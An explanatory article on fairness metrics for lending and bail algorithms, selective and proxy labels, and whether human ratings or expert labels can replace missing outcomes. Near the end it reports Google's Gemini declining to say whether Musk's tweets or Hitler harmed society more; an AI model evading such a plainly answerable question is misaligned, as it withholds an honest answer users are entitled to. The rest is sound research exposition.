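# Human fairness ratings as a substitute for outcome-based fairness metrics

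## What do fairness metrics need, and why are outcomes often missing?

Human fairness ratings are people's judgments, usually on a numerical scale, of how fair a decision or a decision-making system is. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, bail, treatment or an interview, and a large research field studies how to measure whether such models treat groups of people fairly. Most of the field's measures compare the model's decisions with what later happened to those people. Often nobody knows what happened, or what would have happened under a different decision, and one response is to use ratings from experts or lay people instead. Whether ratings are a good substitute depends first on what the measures need and why the information is missing.

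In an algorithmic audit, someone such as a regulator, a researcher or the firm itself examines such a system to find out whether it works as it should and whom it harms. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes the standard procedure for fairness, in which the auditor picks a metric, computes it as a single number on a set of test cases, and compares the number with a fixed threshold. A common threshold is the "four-fifths rule", under which one group's rate of favourable decisions must be at least 80% of the other's. Ferrara argues that a single number is unreliable for small groups, where chance alone can produce a large gap. The example below ignores chance, because missing outcomes would be a problem even with unlimited data.

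### One lender, several metrics

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 54 of them, along with 6 of the 40 who would not. In group B, 40 would repay, and the lender approves 28 of them, along with 6 of the 60 who would not. The outcome label records whether an applicant repays, and an auditor checks predictions against it. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome, here 60% in A and 40% in B.

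| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 28 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 6 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 34 | 54 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 34% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 10% |
| Share of approved who repay | 90% | 82% |

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, regardless of outcomes. This lender fails it because one group's approval rate, 34%, is little more than half the other's, 60%. An auditor can check this with only the decisions and each applicant's group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to the metric in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving good risks in one group and bad risks in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Second, it rules out even a perfect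 predictor of repayment whenever the groups repay at different rates.

Their own proposal, equalized odds, uses the outcome. It requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in each group. The true positive rate is the share approved among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share approved among people who would default. Hardt and his co-authors also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only that the true positive rates be equal, so people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in either group. In the example, that chance is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and six creditworthy people in A and twelve in B are denied a loan.

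Calibration applies to scores. If a model gives a set of people an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% of them should repay in each group. The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no decision is predictive parity, which holds when approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. Here the rates are 90% and 82%, so predictive parity does not quite hold.

Of these metrics, only demographic parity works without outcome labels. The others are outcome-based and can reveal differences that approval rates cannot. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, give an invented insurance fraud case in which a third of the men's claims and a third of the women's are fraudulent. The model lets through 79% of the men's honest claims and 57% of the women's, a gap that can be measured only by knowing which claims were honest.

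### Why the metrics cannot all hold at once

The lender could improve its model for group B and still not equalize every metric. Suppose the model now approves 36 of the 40 applicants in B who would repay and only 4 of the 60 who would not. The true positive rate is then 90% in both groups, and 90% of approved applicants repay in both. But the false positive rate is 6.7% in B and 15% in A, and the approval rate is 40% in B and 60% in A. If the lender raises B's false positive rate to 15% as well, it approves nine applicants who will default, and the share of B's approved applicants who repay drops to 80%.

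Better modelling, short of perfect prediction, does not get round this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together by an identity. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that prove correct, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal: scores are calibrated within each group, people with positive outcomes have the same average score in each group, and people with negative outcomes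 do too. Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics was about this issue. COMPAS, a commercial risk score made by Northpointe, estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an analysis by ProPublica journalists, compared defendants' scores with their records over the following two years. The score was right about equally often for both races, 59% of the time for white defendants and 63% for black defendants, but its errors differed. Here "positive" means reoffending, so a false positive is the error that harms the defendant. ProPublica found a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score labeled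 low-risk, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, and other researchers showed that it is calibrated. Both sides' calculations were correct. Chouldechova noted that the recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Choosing between the metrics requires a value judgment, which Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to make. This is one reason people turn to human judgment, and it would still apply if every outcome were recorded.

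### Selective labels

The outcomes are usually not on file. A real lender doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. With only that information, the original lender would know that 54 of its 60 borrowers in group A repaid, and 28 of its 34 in group B. It would also know that it refused 40 people in A and 66 in B, but it couldn't tell from its records whether none, some or all of them would have repaid.

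The true positive rate in A is 54 divided by the sum of 54 and an unknown number between 0 and 40, so it lies between 57% and 100%. In B it lies between 30% and 100%. The records are therefore consistent with the real gap of 20 points, but also with a gap of 70 points in favour of A or 43 points in favour of B.

Computing the true positive rate on approved applicants alone can't reveal a disparity between groups. Every borrower who repaid had been approved, so the rate is 54 out of 54 in one group and 28 out of 28 in the other. An auditor relying on these rates would certify a lender that rejects three in ten of the group B applicants who would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in this metric among approved people is always zero, however the lender behaves. They add that a model trained to shrink disparities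 among approved people can learn to mask the disparity in the whole population.

A lender can still measure approval rates and the share of approved applicants who repay. It can also check calibration, but only at scores high enough for approval.

This situation, in which the decision itself determines whose outcomes are observed, is called selective labels. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting the problem as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that made very small loans. If the model would have refused someone the loan officers approved, he could check its decision against repayment data,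 but if it would have approved someone they refused, there was no loan to check. He also couldn't safely infer the answer from approved applicants with similar files, because human decision-makers may respond to things that nobody writes down, and the refused applicants may have differed in just those respects.

Waiting does not solve this problem and can make it worse. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies lenders that keep retraining a model on the loans they approved. A group that the model refuses at the start never enters the training data, so the lender never finds out whether those refusals were wrong. In one simulation, this happened to 15% of the population in every round. The paper scores models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. On the visible data, the model that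 refused this group scored 0.811, slightly better than a model that began with a representative sample, which scored 0.795. An auditor with access only to the visible data would therefore have preferred the first model, even though it scored 0.660 on the whole population and the second scored 0.756.

The problem remains open. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally analyzes what an auditor can infer about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when only some labels are visible.

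Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only after a favourable decision. For example, an untested patient either has the disease or does not, while a loan that the bank never made has no repayment history. A rater who supplies the missing label is guessing at a fact in the first case and at what would have happened in the second. Experience can inform both guesses, since a bank could lend to some people like those it refused and see whether they repay.

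### Proxy labels

In other cases everyone has a label, but for the wrong outcome. The COMPAS data are the standard example. The court cares about reoffending, but the data record rearrests, which are a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for the outcome of interest. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no recorded rearrest may well have reoffended without getting caught.

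Using rearrest records to measure reoffending can distort fairness comparisons, especially when police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. Suppose there are two groups of 100 released defendants, and 50 people in each group reoffend. In each group, the risk score flags 40 of the 50 who reoffend and 10 of the 50 who don't, so the actual false positive rate is 20% in both groups and equalized odds holds. Now suppose police catch 40 of the 50 reoffenders in the first group but only 20 of the 50 in the second, regardless of whether the score flagged them. In the first group, 60 people have no rearrest on record, and the score flagged 18 of them. In the second, 80 people have no rearrest on record, and the score flagged 34 of them. The measured false positive rates are therefore 30% and 42.5%, a disparity that comes entirely from policing. With different numbers, the same mechanism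 can hide a real disparity.

There is evidence that arrest rates do vary in this way. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) calls the problem label bias and cites research from Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) concludes that one cannot even measure algorithmic fairness in the COMPAS setting without an unbiased record of who reoffended. That may be a little too strong, because an auditor could at least put limits on the error with good independent estimates of how often each group's offenders escape arrest, though rearrest records alone cannot supply those estimates.

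Ordinary mistakes in the records are a smaller problem. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stood. Researchers could find and correct this error because the files contained the right dates, but the files contain nothing about crimes that the police never solved.

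Organisations accept proxies mostly because they already collect them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes health systems that want to offer extra care to the sickest patients and use models that predict future medical costs to find them. Billing records include costs but not need, and a patient who has trouble getting care may be very ill and still have small bills.

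### Distant outcomes, and questions that no fact settles

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. Liu and colleagues report that an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year trial at Georgia State University. A university that wants to know this year whether its advising model disadvantages some group of first-year students has no graduation data for them, and it may well have replaced the model by the time it does. It will probably use an earlier measure, such as first-year grades, and then it has to deal with the problems of using a proxy.

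All these situations have a right answer, at least in principle, but some questions do not. A medical school wants to admit people who will become good doctors. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on machine learning in medical selection, describes what researchers in that field named "the criterion problem", the lack of consensus on what a good doctor is. Studies that try to validate selection tests have often used supervisors' ratings instead.

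Expert labelling is common in medicine. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* lists specialists' readings of scans as one source of labels, alongside proxies and instruments, and warns that every type can carry bias. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong to see cancer on a scan, but no comparable test can show whether someone is a good doctor. More time, complete records and a perfectly run experiment would not settle that question, because people disagree about what would count as the answer. Whether a lender's policy is fair may be the same kind of question, since the fairness metrics conflict and mathematics gives no basis for choosing between them.

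When a real outcome exists but hasn't been observed, a rating is an estimate of it. An auditor who obtains the outcome for even a modest sample of cases can see how far off the raters were, and whether they were further off for one group than for another. When no fact settles the matter, the rating may be the only evidence. The auditor can still check whether raters agree with each other and judge similar cases alike, but can't check the ratings against an outcome, so a prejudice that all the raters shared would look like ordinary agreement.

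## What is proposed, and why would human ratings help?

An auditor of the lender described above has no repayment records for the 106 refused applicants. Human judgment could fill that gap in two ways, which are easy to confuse but fail differently.

### Rated labels and direct fairness ratings

The auditor could ask for rated labels. Experienced loan officers read the 106 files and judge whether each applicant would have repaid, and the auditor uses their judgments to compute the true positive rate. If the officers identify exactly the six creditworthy applicants the lender refused in group A and the twelve in group B, the auditor gets the real rates of 90% and 70%. If they identify all six in A but only five of the twelve in B, the rate for B becomes 28 out of 33, or 85%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. Raters who underestimate group B make the lender look fairer than it is, because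 each creditworthy applicant they overlook is left out of the rate's denominator.

Alternatively, the auditor could ask for direct fairness ratings. People see the lender's decisions, or a description of how the lender makes them, and rate how fair the decisions seem. The auditor doesn't need to estimate who would have repaid or calculate a true positive rate. Repayment records couldn't disprove an average rating of 5 on a seven-point scale, because the rating doesn't predict repayment. But the auditor also can't convert a 5 into a gap between groups, and there is no counterpart of the four-fifths rule for deciding whether a 5 passes.

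A survey can instead ask people which metric the auditor should use. It might find that the public cares most about creditworthy people being refused, which would favour equal opportunity. Some researchers treat whichever metric best matches lay judgment as the right one. Such a survey may help the auditor choose between conflicting metrics, but the auditor still has to compute the chosen metric. For any metric other than demographic parity, that requires knowing who would have repaid, which the survey doesn't reveal.

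Several of the best-known designs turn out to need outcomes after all, or to collect something other than fairness ratings.

### Asking whether an input is fair to use

In the simplest design, people rate the fairness of the information used to make decisions rather than the decisions themselves. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail, and that the program considered, for example, the criminal history of a defendant's family and friends. They saw a sample question ("How many of your friends have ever been arrested?") and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that using this information was fair.

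The 196 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges, and 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's own criminal history. Only 21% said the same of education and school behaviour. More than half rated five of the ten features unfair. Participants split almost evenly on personality, which 46% called fair and 44% unfair.

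To explain these answers, the researchers also asked participants to rate each feature on eight properties. Four of these were whether the feature is reliable, relevant, private and within a person's control. The other four were whether it could cause a breach of bail, create a vicious cycle, have negative effects on legally protected groups, or result from belonging to such a group. A simple statistical model using only these eight ratings correctly predicted whether a participant would call a feature fair about 88% of the time. Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point on its scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47.

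The two properties connected with discrimination had no statistically significant effect once the model controlled for the other six. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people's concerns about fairness extend well beyond discrimination, which seems right. But the result is a problem for an auditor who wants to replace equalized odds with human ratings. Participants' ratings were barely related to their own beliefs about whether a feature would harm protected groups, and equalized odds is supposed to detect that kind of harm. A lender could also use only features that everyone approves of, such as income and past repayments, and still turn away creditworthy people in one group more often than in another.

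The researchers interpret the disagreements hopefully. Participants seemed to reason alike from the properties to the verdict and to differ mainly over the properties themselves, especially the causal ones. Perhaps data could settle the facts, leaving surveys to supply the moral weights. But finding out whether a feature causes people to breach bail requires data on who breached bail, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

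### Asking whether two people should be treated alike

Another approach uses individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. The principle is hard to apply because someone has to define "similar". In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) let raters judge similarity case by case. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether the two defendants in each pair should get the same prediction. One pair was a white man of 25 with six prior offences and a black man of 29 with ten, both charged with felonies. The researchers did not tell the students who had gone on to reoffend or give them guidance on what fairness meant.

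Each judgement that two people should be treated alike then became a constraint on a model. If the model gives one person an 80% chance of a favourable prediction and the other 50%, the difference is 0.3. The researchers set a limit, γ, on this difference. At γ = 0 the chances must be identical, and at γ = 1 the constraint has no effect. An algorithm then searches for the most accurate model within the limit.

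The method measures accuracy against recorded reoffending, so it still depends on outcome labels, although the raters' judgments do not. An auditor with no outcome data could collect the same judgments and count the pairs that raters wanted treated alike but the lender treated differently.

The result would depend heavily on who the raters were. For some students, the algorithm could satisfy most of their constraints with little loss of accuracy, while for others the error rate rose almost linearly from 32% towards the 50% expected from random guessing. Students who had chosen more pairs tended to produce less accurate models, but even among those who had chosen about 16, the error rate varied by nearly eight percentage points at the same γ. Jung and colleagues also found that respecting the students' constraints tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants,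 but much less so between other pairs of racial groups.

Pairwise judgments also miss mistreatment that applies equally to everyone. The paper illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. After the police broke up protests at Columbia University in the 1960s, he reportedly said that they had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone else. Similarly, a lender that refused every applicant would pass a test based only on pairs.

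Later work has tried to make the auditors more trustworthy. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) replaces the single auditor with a panel, because people have implicit biases and the parties concerned may not all trust the same person. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) has auditors judge whether each person got what their own attributes and merits called for, rather than compare that person's treatment with anyone else's, so a lender that refused everybody would no longer pass.

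### Learning a model of the auditor

A lender may have a million applicants, too many for a person to judge without tiring. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) proposes collecting a modest number of judgments from an auditor, fitting a statistical model to them, and using the model to predict the auditor's judgments on the remaining cases.

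The method assumes an auditor who sees a case x has a private view, f(x), of what the right output would be. The auditor compares it with the system's output, g(x), and calls the output unfair if the two differ by at least some tolerance ε. For example, an auditor who thinks a defendant with several earlier offences deserves a high risk score will object to a low one. The task is to estimate f from the auditor's answers.

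Telukunta and Nadendla prove that a system is approximately fair if its scores stay close to those of a fair auditor. Suppose the system's scores are always within ε of the auditor's, and the auditor's scores for any two similar people differ by less than δ. Then the system's scores for those two people differ by less than 2ε + δ. The proof adds three differences: between the system's and the auditor's scores for the first person, between the auditor's scores for the two people, and between the auditor's and the system's scores for the second person. On a ten-point risk scale with ε and δ both equal to 1, the system's scores for similar people are less than three points apart.

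The guarantee depends on how fair the auditor is. If the auditor judges one group more harshly, f reflects that bias, and a system with the same bias will pass.

For their test with real people, Telukunta and Nadendla reused an earlier experiment in which 400 crowd workers each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The workers did not rate fairness, and their predictions are much closer to rated labels. Telukunta and Nadendla treat each worker's predictions as that worker's private standard. Logistic regression, a standard method, reproduced the answers of 249 workers with more than 80% accuracy, which is encouraging for automation, but it did not reach that accuracy for the other 151.

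Most workers' predictions fitted none of three standard notions of group fairness: demographic parity, equalized odds, and calibration, which the paper defines as equal predictive value across groups. With groups defined by gender, 64.5% of workers' predictions fitted none of them. With groups defined by race, 90.5% fitted none, 9.5% fitted calibration, and none fitted demographic parity or equalized odds. The paper presents these percentages as shares of the 249 workers, but they don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 249, as they would out of 400.

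An auditor can't assume that a crowd's judgments will be a noisy version of some familiar metric, but the result doesn't show that nine in ten people reject the standard metrics. Each worker judged only 50 defendants, so a group's rate may rest on two dozen predictions or fewer, and one changed answer can move it by four points or more. The workers also weren't trying to satisfy a metric. The paper describes workers whose guesses happened to have equal predictive value across groups as preferring calibration, but making such guesses doesn't express a preference.

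### Building a metric from judgments of desert

If people's judgments don't fit the existing formulas, perhaps researchers should derive a formula from the judgments. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions...*, begin with an idea from economics and political philosophy called equality of opportunity. It divides the facts about a person into circumstance, which should not affect how well they fare, and desert, which can justify unequal treatment. Utility is how much the decision benefits or harms them. The rule is that people with equal desert should have the same prospects whatever their circumstances. Write F(u | c, d) for the distribution of utility u among people with circumstance c and desert d. Then for all circumstances c and c′ and every level of desert d:

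F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

Equalized odds is the special case in which circumstance is group membership, desert is the true outcome and utility is the model's prediction. It therefore contains a moral claim, since using it for bail implies that what a defendant deserves depends only on whether they will reoffend. Yaghini and colleagues wanted to know whether people agree with that claim.

Ninety participants on Mechanical Turk each answered 55 questions about invented defendants based on the COMPAS data. In the first five, they judged whether it was ethically acceptable for race, gender, age, the charge and the number of prior convictions to affect a decision. If a participant rejected an attribute, it counted as circumstance. In each of the next 25, participants saw two defendants, were told whether each would in fact reoffend, and chose which one deserved more leniency. The last 25 added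 the algorithm's prediction, and participants chose which defendant would benefit more from it. The defendants in each pair differed in at most two attributes, to keep the comparison manageable. Participants could answer "clearly" or "possibly" but could not call it a tie.

To turn these choices into numbers, the researchers assumed that each participant scores a defendant by adding up weighted attributes and usually, though not always, picks the one with the higher score. In a probit model, the chance of picking the first defendant is

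P(first) = Φ(δ · (x₁ − x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ list the two defendants' attributes, including whether they reoffend, and δ is the participant's set of weights. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated the weights by finding those that made the participant's answers most likely, counting "clearly" twice as much as "possibly". They estimated the weights for utility the same way.

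| Attribute of the defendant | Average weight in desert | Average weight in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Not white | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Male | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Under 25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 | −0.09 |
| Prior convictions | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Reoffends within two years | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Algorithm predicts high risk | not shown | −0.43 |

A positive weight in the desert column means participants thought the attribute made someone more deserving of leniency. The values come from the paper's table; its text swaps the weights for the charge and prior convictions. The charge counted for slightly more than whether the defendant would reoffend, which is hard to reconcile with equalized odds.

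Most participants had said that race and gender should not affect the decision, but neither weight is zero. The effects are small. A rater with exactly the average weights would have a 54% chance of choosing the non-white defendant from two who differed only in race, and about a 58% chance of choosing the woman from two who differed only in gender. One participant explained wanting to be lenient because the system imprisons minorities at such high rates. A person can hold that view while believing that race should be irrelevant in a just system, so the effects don't necessarily reflect prejudice or carelessness. But participants answered the two kinds of question differently on the same principle, and an auditor who asked only one kind would have missed the discrepancy.

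The researchers combined the individual answers in two ways. The simpler method counts an attribute as circumstance if more than half of the participants do, and averages everyone's weights. The second assumes that each person's weights are a noisy version of a set that society shares, and estimates both together. The two methods produced broadly similar results, except that the second gave far more weight to prior convictions, the attribute on which participants agreed most.

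Yaghini and colleagues report that their fairness notion equalized utility across groups better than existing methods did. This is weak support because they derived the measure of utility from the same participants' answers. More important for an auditor with missing outcomes, the formula includes whether the defendant reoffends, so the metric it constructs needs outcome labels, just as equalized odds does. An auditor could leave reoffending out of the questions and the formula, but this would remove the factor with the second-largest weight in desert.

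The researchers say they do not advocate relying on the average opinion of ordinary people to settle moral dilemmas. They used crowd workers because it was quick and cheap, and their participants were 73% white and 65% liberal. They argue that a majority should not determine a minority's rights, and that any real use would need a way to overrule opinions that violate basic rights or reflect harmful stereotypes.

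### The case for ratings

The most obvious advantage of human ratings is speed. A university would have to wait six years to learn whether its advising model had affected graduation rates, but it could convene a panel of raters this month, while it still had time to change the model. A lender could likewise collect ratings before approving its first loan. Even if ratings are less accurate than outcome data, they may be more useful because they can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

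Ratings can also reflect context that a formula leaves out. Jung and colleagues point out that people often can't define fairness but can recognise a case of unfairness. Their example is the tennis player James Blake. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams at the 2018 US Open, Blake said he had said worse to umpires without being punished. He could make that comparison without a theory of refereeing, and it would be hard to list in advance every consideration that made it a good one.

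Human ratings may also help when the outcome label is a poor proxy. An audit that uses rearrest as its label will repeat whatever distortions policing has put into the arrest records. One of Yaghini's participants objected that prior convictions were themselves the product of a racially biased justice system, and a rater who believes this can discount them. But raters see the same arrests and convictions in the files and have to guess how much to discount them, so they can correct for the distortions only to the extent that they understand them.

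Finally, ratings can give people affected by decisions some say in how those decisions are judged. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of perceived fairness and found several researchers arguing that algorithmic decision systems need this kind of input to be legitimate. But 23 of those studies took place in the United States, and hardly any looked outside Western democracies. Jung and colleagues used undergraduates instead of defendants, and acknowledge that the people most affected were hard to reach.

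Better recruitment could fix that, but the argument from legitimacy would still apply to only part of what an auditor needs to know. Borrowers have a strong claim to be heard on whether it is worse to refuse a good applicant or to approve a bad one, but they have no special knowledge of whether 12 particular people would have repaid.

### Where there is no outcome to miss

The case for human ratings is strongest when no outcome exists even in principle, as with political slant. In 2025, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used ratings to measure slant in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They put questions on 30 contested topics to 24 models, showed the answers to Americans without naming the models, and averaged their judgments of which way each answer leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how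 American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on the direction of the slant. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was more pronounced. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, participants found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

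Hall defends the method in *AI's Political Architecture*, his own account of the research. He argues that whether to abolish the death penalty has no objectively correct answer against which an auditor could score a model, and that users' perceptions determine whether they will trust the model. He also objects to letting AI companies' own models do the grading, partly because the public would have little reason to believe the results and partly because models' grades often diverged from those of Americans. This divergence is also a reason for caution about replacing a panel of raters with a model trained to imitate them.

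Here the researchers set out to measure perceived slant itself, so the ratings are a direct measure rather than a substitute. In lending, by contrast, whether a refused applicant would have repaid doesn't depend on anyone's perception. The ratings still depend on who supplies them, and a French or Indian sample might well put the neutral point somewhere else. They also don't measure accuracy, and Hall concedes that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a right one slanted. He recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and he concludes that developers need tests of factual accuracy alongside any score for slant.

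## Can expert judgments supply the missing labels?

Loan officers who label refused applicants' files will get some wrong, but their labels can still be useful. How much the mistakes distort a fairness audit depends on how they are distributed across groups and on whether the experts and the algorithm tend to be wrong about the same people.

### What rating errors do to a metric

Suppose an algorithm has true positive rate T and false positive rate F in a group with base rate p. Raters label every case, marking a truly positive case as positive with probability s and a truly negative case as positive with probability f, so a perfect rater has s = 1 and f = 0. The auditor has only the raters' labels, and computes the algorithm's approval rate among the people the raters marked positive.

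Those rater-positive people come from two sources. A fraction s·p of the group are true positives whom the raters recognised, and a fraction f·(1 − p) are true negatives whom they mislabelled. If rater and algorithm err independently given the outcome, the algorithm approves a share T of the first set and a share F of the second. Therefore:

measured true positive rate = [T·s·p + F·f·(1 − p)] / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

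If w is the share of the raters' positives that really are positive, the true positive rate measured against their labels is w·T + (1 − w)·F, where T and F are the algorithm's actual true and false positive rates. The raters' mistakes mix some of the false positive rate into the measured true positive rate. Any useful algorithm has F below T, so these mistakes make it look worse than it is, and the effect is larger in the group where the raters' positives are less reliable.

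Two examples show how this can affect a comparison. In both, p = 0.5, F = 0.2 and s = 0.9 in every group.

| | True rate T | Raters' f | Reliability w | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap, group 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| False gap, group 2 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.615 |
| Hidden gap, group 1 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Hidden gap, group 2 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In the first example, the algorithm treats creditworthy people in both groups alike, but the audit finds a gap of more than 12 points because the raters are too generous to group 2. They rate many people who would default as creditworthy, the algorithm correctly refuses most of those people, and the audit counts the refusals as errors. In the second example, creditworthy people in group 2 are worse off by 10 points, but the audit finds no gap.

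Trying to close a false gap does harm. To raise group 2's measured rate from 0.615 to 0.74 without changing F, a developer would have to raise its actual rate from 80% to 98%, leaving group 1 at 80%. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting biased labels, cites a 2021 analysis by Wang and colleagues showing that enforcing parity while ignoring such differences in label error can make a model less accurate and less fair.

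The measured rates can differ between groups even when raters treat both groups the same. Suppose T = 0.8, F = 0.2, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 60% in one and 30% in the other. The measured rates are then 72.3% and 59.5%, because the second group has a larger share of true negatives for raters to mislabel.

Comparing the raters' total with a rough estimate of the number of positives is a weak check on their labels, because missed positives and false positives can cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested an AI model, Zephyr, as an annotator of hateful tweets. Zephyr marked 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, exactly the right share, but missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. If an auditor used labels this inaccurate to test a filter with T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, and the labeling errors were independent of the filter's errors,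 the filter's measured true positive rate would be about 61% instead of 80%.

### Undoing the errors

If the auditor knows s and f for each group, they can solve the formula for the true rates. Medical researchers have done this for decades because they often evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared the main correction methods in simulations. Staquet and colleagues' method recovered the true rates well when the two tests erred independently.

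The correction can be large. In one of their clinical examples, doctors had evaluated a cell test for precancerous lesions against biopsies, and the test appeared to detect 65% of the lesions. An earlier study had put the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. After correcting for the biopsy's errors, the researchers estimated that the cell test detected 89%.

Using this correction for fairness presents two difficulties. When fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people have the condition, it can give impossible results, such as a detection rate above 100%, so it is least dependable for a group with very few positives. The auditor also needs the raters' error rates for each group, and finding those normally takes some cases with known outcomes because rated labels alone don't contain enough information. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives an example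 with three test results per patient, where the eight possible combinations of results cannot determine all the unknown error rates and correlations. The analysts therefore have to make assumptions about some of them, including that the reference test's errors are independent of the other tests' errors.

### Mistakes that raters share with the algorithm

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose, at the opposite extreme, that a rater always agrees with the algorithm. Everyone the algorithm approved then counts as a true positive and everyone it refused counts as a true negative, so the measured true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group. The audit finds no errors or disparity, no matter how many people the algorithm wrongly refused.

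Partial agreement has the same effect, but milder. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a new test detects 80% of infections and the reference test detects 50%, with no false alarms. If the tests err independently, comparing the new test with the reference gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the comparison gives 96%, because the reference finds 50 of every 100 infected people and the new test finds 48 of those 50. The calculation leaves out the patients whom both tests miss.

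Suppose this happens in only one group. An algorithm that recognises 80% of creditworthy people in both groups would then appear to recognise 80% in one and 96% in the other. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the standard corrections failed when errors were correlated, so knowing s and f would not be enough to correct the audit.

The earlier example of loan officers who overlooked seven of the twelve creditworthy applicants in group B was also a case of dependence. If raters overlook creditworthy people at random and never label a defaulter creditworthy, the measured true positive rate is unaffected, because they overlook the same proportion of approved and refused people. But those officers labelled only the refused applicants, so everyone they overlooked had been refused.

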